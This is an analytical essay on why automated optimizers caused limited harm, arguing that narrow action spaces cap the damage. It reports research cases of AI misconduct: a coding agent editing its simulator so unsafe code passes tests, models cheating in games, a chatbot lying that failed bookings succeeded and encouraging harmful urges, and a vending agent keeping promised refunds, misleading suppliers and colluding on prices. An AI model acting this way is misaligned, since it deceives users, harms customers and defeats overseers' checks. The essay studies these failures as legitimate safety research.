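Plausibly, competition gives a firm a reason to pursue its metric harder, while automation removes obstacles that used to slow the firm down, such as the time people take to react, their reluctance to do something unpleasant, and the cost of trying many versions of it.

Faster reactions made the trading race more expensive without ending it, but they discouraged petrol stations from starting a price war. Removing human reluctance matters only where people were reluctant in the first place. RealPage's designers described such reluctance among leasing agents, but there is no sign of it at the lone petrol stations.

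Automation can make a firm's advertising far more exaggerated without any change in the firm's motives or competition, because it lets the firm try more drafts. Suppose every draft of an ad has some honest appeal and some exaggeration, which vary independently and by the same amount, and customers respond to the sum. A firm under pressure from rivals will run the draft that gets the best response. If it has two drafts, the winner will on average be 0.4 standard deviations more exaggerated than a typical draft. With ten drafts the figure is 1.1, and with 100 it is 1.8. Honest appeal rises by the same amounts, so customers may still benefit overall. A copywriter might produce two drafts in a morning, while a language model can produce 100 in minutes.

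High-frequency trading fits this combined explanation best, because competition made speed valuable and software made even millionths of a second matter. Newsrooms also fit, though they had live data instead of an optimizer. Autobidders need less outside pressure because they are designed to use any slack in an advertiser's target. The explanation is a poor fit for Facebook's weighting of angry reactions and doesn't apply to Knight Capital's software failure.

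The petrol-station method could help settle the dispute about rents. Researchers would look for apartment buildings that adopted the software when no nearby rival used it. If their rents stayed level with those of similar buildings, as margins did at lone petrol stations, that would suggest leasing agents' empathy had never lowered rents much. If rents rose, coordination with neighbors couldn't be the reason. Researchers would then have to separate the effect of lost empathy from that of better forecasting, perhaps by checking whether rents rose most in buildings where agents had known their tenants for years.

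## Narrow action spaces as a limit on harm

One possible reason the harm stopped where it did is that the software couldn't do very much. A feed can only rank posts, an autobidder can only set a bid, and rent software can only recommend a rent. However well they optimize, none of them can lobby a legislator, hide records from an auditor or buy more computers. Competition and automation may explain why firms pursued their metrics harder, but they don't explain why the harm was limited.

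Grace describes a range of systems that all have the same target, keeping a room at 68 degrees. The simplest is an ordinary thermostat, and a more capable version also controls the windows. The most extreme system takes any worthwhile opportunity to control the temperature, even if that means paying for research, influencing the owner's culture or building a mining empire. The optimizers in the table search much harder than a thermostat, but they can take nearly as few kinds of action.

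| System | What it can do | Scale | Worst harm on record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook and YouTube | Order posts, recommend videos and groups | Billions of users | Facebook's tools led to 64% of joins to extremist groups, by its own 2016 estimate |
| X's feed | Order posts | Nearly 5,000 people in the largest experiment | Angrier posts and a small shift in opinions |
| German news site | Move one article into one slot | 155 million visits | Slightly narrower reading |
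| High-frequency traders | Send and cancel orders | 537 races a day in the average large London stock | About 17% of investors' trading costs |
| Flash Crash and Knight Capital programs | Send orders | 4 million trades in 45 minutes at Knight | Trades 60% away from recent prices; a $460 million loss |
| Autobidders and ad delivery | Place bids, choose who sees an ad | Millions of auctions a day for one large retailer | Job ads with a 90% male audience |
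| Meta's and Google's ad auctions | Block, rank and price ads | 15 billion ads a day with clear signs of fraud on Meta | Fraud against Meta's users |
| Rent software | Recommend a rent, or set one within limits | 4.2 million apartments | Rents perhaps $25 to $53 a month higher |
| Petrol-station software | Set a price | About 30% of 16,000 German stations | Margins 38% higher where two neighbors both adopted it |

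The companies' employees could do far more than the software could. They could conceal things, which the software could not, and they sometimes did. Meta's staff deleted the suspicious ads that Japanese regulators were likely to find, and Google's staff looked for a way to raise prices without telling advertisers that the auction involved chance.

### What happens to whatever the metric omits

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) analyzes what an optimizer does to things its metric leaves out. It describes the world as a list of attributes, *s*₁ to *s*ₗ, and assumes people want more of each. Resources are limited, so the attributes can't all increase without limit. Each attribute *i* also has a lowest possible level, *b*ᵢ. The metric rises with some attributes and ignores the rest.

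If the optimizer eventually settles on a state *s*\*, then for every omitted attribute *k*,

*s*\*ₖ = *b*ₖ

When the optimizer can no longer raise its score, everything the metric omits is at its minimum. If an omitted attribute were above its minimum, the optimizer could still raise its score by lowering that attribute a little and using the freed resources for something the metric includes.

Their example is a feed with four attributes: ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Total value is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. The metric includes only revenue and quality. The feed starts unranked, with 1 unit each of revenue and quality and 7 units each of diversity and well-being, for a total of 16. As the optimizer shifts resources toward the metric, the total first rises to 20, when all four are at 5. It then falls to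 about 14.1, when revenue and quality are each about 7.1 and the other two are at zero.

The community ends up slightly worse off than it started, and the loss is small because well-being in this example cannot fall below zero. A second theorem gives the conditions for an unlimited loss. Roughly, changing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable, and at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough.

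A made-up example shows how much that last condition matters. Let *m* be the metric and *w* something it omits, such as customers' savings. The two sum to 100, so *w* = 100 − *m*, and a negative *w* means debt. Total value is 20√*m* + *w*, so each extra unit of the metric is worth less than the one before.

| Lowest level to which the system can push *w* | Metric when it stops | Total value |
|---|---|---|
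| 100 (it can't affect *w*) | 0 | 100 |
| 0 | 100 | 200 |
| −300 | 400 | 100 |
| −800 | 900 | −200 |
| −2,400 | 2,500 | −1,400 |

The metric and the optimizer are the same in every row, yet the system in the second row happens to stop at the best possible point and the one in the last row ruins its customers. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell treat the minimum as something set by the world. But a system's available actions can also set a minimum, if none of them can lower something past a certain level. Rent software, for instance, can't take more from tenants than they will pay to avoid moving.

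### Ability and the amount people must specify

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) make a related argument in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*. They model agents that are rewarded only for outcomes, however they achieve them, and in their model the danger comes from competence. An untrained robot that acts at random will probably fall over and lie there, which is useless but harmless. An extremely capable robot with a randomly chosen goal might rearrange the world into something nobody wants.

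They prove a lower limit on how much designers must convey about their values if a very capable agent is to stay above a chosen safety level:

information needed ≥ *D* / *p*

Here *p* is the chance, averaged over possible environments, that a capable agent could bring about the single easiest outcome if it tried. *D*, measured in bits, grows as the value of expertly pursuing a random goal (strictly, the average value plus half a standard deviation) falls further below the safety level.

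Suppose *p* is one in a million and the safety level is 0.5. If pursuing a random goal is worth 0.01, *D* is about 2.3 bits and the designers must convey at least 2.3 million bits. If the agent can do so little that pursuing a random goal is worth 0.45, the minimum drops to about 7,000 bits. A feed is much closer to the second case, because one that maximized a random score would show people posts in a strange order.

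The made-up numbers also show a weakness in the argument, because the required 2.3 million bits are only about 290 kilobytes, less than many photographs. Marklund and colleagues call the requirement impractical because they think describing one safe outcome might take terabytes, and designers might need to list millions or billions of outcomes in case some prove unattainable. Nobody has measured these quantities for a real system. The proof also assumes that knowing how people value one outcome reveals nothing about how they value another. A second version relaxes this assumption for outcomes within the same cluster but keeps it between clusters.

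They also prove what they call Goldilocks' Law. However little the designers convey, some metric will let an agent do better than harmless inaction, provided something keeps the agent close enough to its default behavior. This resembles the second row of the table above, where limited reach was better than none.

The paper's practical example is a coding agent at a power company, scored on how few outages occur and whether its code passes simulated safety tests. The agent reduces outages by loosening the thresholds that trigger protective shutdowns, then edits the simulator so that the code still passes. Facebook's ranking software could raise engagement in ways that harmed users, but it couldn't rewrite the surveys that asked them whether a post was bad for the world.

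### Experiments that changed the available actions

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) tested how the effects of flawed metrics change as software becomes more capable. They trained programs on four simulated tasks: controlling cars, setting social-distancing rules in a pandemic, giving insulin to a diabetic patient and playing an Atari game. They tried nine flawed metrics across these tasks and compared each program's score with how well it served the real goal.

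In one traffic task, the goal was a short average commute, but the metric was average speed. Small neural networks let a car merge from a ramp, which slowed the other cars slightly. Larger networks stopped the car on the ramp. Suppose merging slows all ten cars to 50 miles an hour. If one car stays on the ramp and the other nine drive at 60, the average speed rises to 54, but the stopped driver's commute never ends.

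In a separate test, Pan and colleagues rounded the car's acceleration to coarser or finer steps. With finer steps, the software scored about the same on the metric but did worse on the real goal. This is direct evidence that more options can increase harm, though it comes from one task and one size of network. The test also varied only the precision of a single kind of action and didn't add new kinds.

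Software can exploit a flawed metric even when it has very few actions to choose from. In one pandemic task, it could only tighten the rules, loosen them or leave them alone. When the metric ignored political costs, larger neural networks imposed strict rules before the public could see signs of an outbreak, which protected both health and the economy but might have provoked unrest. Across all the tasks, five of the nine metrics tested led to worse results on the real goal as the networks grew, and in four of those five the drop was sudden. A company that gradually makes its software more capable may therefore get little warning before results worsen.

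*GUI Exploration Lab* (2025) describes training software to navigate app screens by clicking. The reward depended mostly on the last step, when the software had to declare the task complete. The software found a shortcut, and its reward rose quickly although it hadn't learned which buttons to click. The researchers responded by reducing the variety of actions it could take. This supports the idea that allowing fewer kinds of action limits the exploitation of a metric, although the change may have helped mainly by closing one loophole.

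More recent models also use loopholes when they are available. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) tested five language models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, in text games where the researchers could verify whether a model had cheated. Most models cheated more as the games got harder. Telling the models to obey the rules reduced cheating but didn't end it, and models that could remember earlier games tended to keep cheating once they had started. Removing the ways to cheat would therefore have been a stronger safeguard than telling the models not to.

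### Small actions repeated on billions of people

One objection is that a small action can do great harm if software repeats it often enough. In *Aligning Recommender Systems as Cause Area*, Vendrov and Nixon used a rough figure of 2.4 billion hours a day for the time people spent on services such as Facebook, YouTube and Netflix in the late 2010s, or 100 million years of human life every year. If better recommendations could improve that time by 1%, the loss from current ones would be equivalent to a million years of healthy life annually. But the 1% is an assumption, and Vendrov and Nixon later added a note conceding that the evidence of concrete harm was "quite weak and speculative".

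In *Human Compatible* (2019), the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell argued that, rather than just showing people what they already like, an algorithm that maximizes clicks can do better by changing them so that their clicks are easier to predict. He reasoned that it would push users toward political extremes, because people with extreme views are more predictable. If he is right, the feed's action space is much wider than it looks, because ordering posts also changes the people who read them.

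*Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes this passage and questions whether it describes current systems. The writer accepts that a sufficiently sophisticated algorithm would change users to make them more predictable, but argues that changing people is hard and that any gain in predictability might be tiny compared with the gain from showing them what they want now. Introducing someone to a new YouTube channel also makes their next clicks more predictable without changing what they value.

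*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) uses simulations to show how the process could work. In the first, a program plays a game against its own previous move. Cooperating loses half a point now but gains a point in the next round. A program that learns only from its immediate reward should never cooperate, and under ordinary training the programs didn't. The researchers then trained many copies at once and repeatedly replaced the worst fifth with altered copies of the best. The programs now often cooperated, even though the reward was the same, because the replacement favored copies that had benefited from their own earlier moves.

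Krueger and colleagues then applied the same procedure to a simulated news service. Showing an article made users more interested in its topic, and users who disliked the top article became less likely to return. With the outer process, the software learned to predict clicks sooner, and both the users' interests and the mix of users changed faster. They had built this drift into the simulation, so they showed only that a change in the training procedure can speed it up. A company that runs A/B tests for weeks and keeps the version with the most engagement may be adding an outer process of this kind, even if each ranking decision is based only on the next click.

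In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) gave simulated recommenders only six mixes of content to choose from. One kind of recommender maximized immediate engagement, another maximized engagement over a series of recommendations, and a third was also penalized for shifting users' preferences. The researchers then used three measures to score the content that users chose.

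| Score for the content users chose | Immediate engagement | Long-term engagement | Long-term, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| By users' preferences at the time | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| By their original preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| By the preferences they would have had with random recommendations | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |

The long-term recommender got the most engagement by moving users toward preferences that were easier to satisfy. Judged by their original preferences, the users' eventual choices had slightly negative value. This happened with only six options, so limiting a system to a short list of actions may not be enough to prevent harm. But Carroll and colleagues chose conditions that favored manipulation, and they wrote that its extent in practice "has yet to be measured".

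*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (2021) describes another simulation, in which the software repeatedly learned to polarize users even though a crude alternative that mostly avoided polarizing them earned similar rewards. A company would therefore have to look for a less polarizing policy, but it might lose little by choosing one.

The evidence from real people is weaker. *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) bases the claim in its title on a model and interactive experiments with hundreds of participants, but acknowledges that researchers still dispute the mechanisms. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, showed people more partisan recommendations on an imitation of YouTube and detected no polarizing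 effect. Participants watched for an average of 23 minutes, according to the University of Pennsylvania's *Naturalistic experiments on YouTube*, so the study is poor evidence about the effects of years of use. An earlier version, *Algorithmic recommendations have limited effects on polarization* (Liu, Baum and colleagues, 2023), acknowledged that academic experiments can't detect effects below a certain size.

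Demoting hostile posts on X changed how people felt about their opponents, although an expert quoted by Science Media Centre España warned that this was a short-term effect at the height of an election. Stray, Thorburn and Bengani (2023) reviewed the wider literature in *From “Filter Bubbles”, “Echo Chambers”, and “Rabbit Holes” to “Feedback Loops”* and found mixed evidence and inconsistent definitions.

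*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) reports a field experiment that comes closer to the feedback Russell described. A temporary campaign to promote social good on a real platform changed what users did, and the recommender learned from the change and reallocated their feeds. Engagement remained different after the campaign ended, so software and users can alter each other's behavior for longer than anyone intended. But people started this change, and the software may just have detected interests that users already had.

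None of this shows that a deployed feed has made people more extreme to predict them better. If it does happen, the effect on each person is probably small or slow. That would make it hard to detect, but it could still matter across a billion users.

### Chatbots trained on users' approval

A chatbot has a wider action space than a feed because it writes the content. A feed can arrange ten posts in about 3.6 million ways. A chatbot that picks each of 100 words from a vocabulary of 1,000 has 10³⁰⁰ possible replies. These include promises, flattery and lies, which a feed can pass on only if someone else has written them.

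In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained a small chatbot, Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct, to win approval from users simulated by other language models. The chatbot had already received safety training and at first behaved well in most situations. The researchers repeatedly collected its most and least popular conversations and trained it on them.

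| Situation | What the chatbot learned to do |
|---|---|
| A user confides a harmful urge | Encourage drug use, theft or violence if the user wanted support for it |
| A booking fails | Say that it had succeeded, or talk the user out of the trip |
| A user considers a risky choice | Leave out the drawbacks |
| A user asks about politics | Agree strongly, however extreme the user's view |

In the first situation, the researchers also tested a version where only 2% of users responded well to harmful encouragement. The chatbot learned to recognize these users from descriptions of their personalities and treated nearly everyone else properly. A company that checked a random sample of conversations could easily miss the harmful ones.

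Two remedies had limited success. Adding ordinary safety training improved the chatbot's scores on safety tests more than its behavior. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked somewhat better but sometimes led to subtler manipulation.

Real users may be harder to please with bad advice, and the simulation's hints about who was gullible may have been unusually clear. The booking test depends less on such assumptions, because any user would be pleased to hear that a booking had gone through. It is also the most relevant to action spaces, because users couldn't see the booking tool and the chatbot could use its messages to hide a failed booking from them.

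OpenAI had a milder version of this problem with real users. On April 25, 2025, it released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, that flattered people and endorsed their doubts and impulses. The company began withdrawing it three days later. In May, it explained that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had probably weakened the signal that kept flattery in check. Before the release, some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but managers went ahead because the automated tests looked good and users in a trial seemed to like it. People at OpenAI could have held the update back by trusting their judgment over the metric, and they withdrew it after the public complained.

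Advertising software that writes its own copy can also do more than an autobidder, which can overpay for an ad but can't make it false. Meta's tool suggested promises of steady income for a test ad, and El and Zou's models made slightly more false claims after training on what customers preferred.

### Agents that run a shop

Agents that run a business can do more than write. In 2025, Andon Labs, a start-up that tests AI agents, created Vending-Bench, a simulation in which a language model starts with $500 and runs a vending machine. The model finds suppliers, emails them, orders stock and sets prices. Its score is the money it has at the end.

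Early models mostly failed through confusion. One misread a routine daily fee as theft and tried to report it to the FBI. By February 2026, the problem had become deception and price-fixing. Andon Labs told Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 to do whatever it took to maximize its bank balance over a simulated year. The model finished with about $8,000 on average. It promised a customer a refund and then kept the money, and it misled suppliers to get better prices. In a version with competing vending machines, it persuaded the models running them to fix prices.

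These tactics are consistent with the idea that a wider action space lets an optimizer do more harm, because each requires sending someone a message. A program that could only set prices couldn't have broken a promise. But the instruction came close to encouraging ruthlessness, and Andon Labs saw signs that the model knew it was in a simulation. It may have acted as people do in Monopoly, where they bankrupt friends without hesitation because it's a game.

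In the spring of 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small, real shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month, in an experiment called Project Vend. The customers, mostly employees, talked Claude into giving them discounts and free items. It also sold metal cubes for less than they had cost and at one point told people to pay into an account that didn't exist. The shop lost money. In a second phase, reported that December, newer models and better tools made the business mostly profitable, but the agents were still easy to mislead. They were ready to agree to buy onions at a fixed future price until an employee pointed out that US law has banned onion futures since 1958.

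The worst conduct comes from simulations, while in the real shop customers did most of the exploiting. Because the two settings used different models and instructions, comparing them can't show whether contact with real people makes an agent behave better. Running the same model in the simulation with and without email would better isolate the effect of the action space.

### Law, departing users and the off switch

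Something other than the software's narrow range of possible actions may have limited the harm in the earlier cases. If so, harm should change when the law or the customers change, even if the software can still do the same things.

In Taiwan, the threat of fines and other measures sharply reduced investment scam ads, although Meta's auction could still do everything it had done before. The auction showed the blocked ads in countries with weaker laws instead.

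Customers' ability to leave is a less reliable limit on harm. Software didn't raise margins at lone petrol stations, perhaps because drivers could fill up elsewhere. But Camden's revenue rose even as more of its tenants moved out, and at Facebook the prospect of fewer visits led the team to demote harmful posts less strongly.

Switching a system off works if someone acts in time. A five-second trading halt helped end the fall in the Flash Crash, but Knight Capital's staff needed 45 minutes to stop their program. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model also includes an off switch. In the worst case, the software sacrifices a great deal of something valuable for a trivial gain in the metric, so the only safe choice is to switch it off immediately and get nothing from it. If the software wastes no resources, people can do better by choosing a metric made up of whatever they currently care about most,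 letting the software improve it for a while, and revising it as their needs change.

Facebook's managers revised their metric in roughly this way, though slowly. The method requires people to see what the software has done. People at Facebook could, because ranking software cannot alter a survey or an experiment. But the chatbot that reported a failed booking as a success hid the information its user needed to object.

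A narrow action space therefore also protects the other limits. Rent software can't persuade a tenant that the apartments across the street are worse, and a trading program can't persuade an exchange not to halt trading. The simulated shopkeeper, which could write to anyone, used its messages to hide from a customer that no refund was coming and to replace competition with an agreement that would be illegal between real shops.
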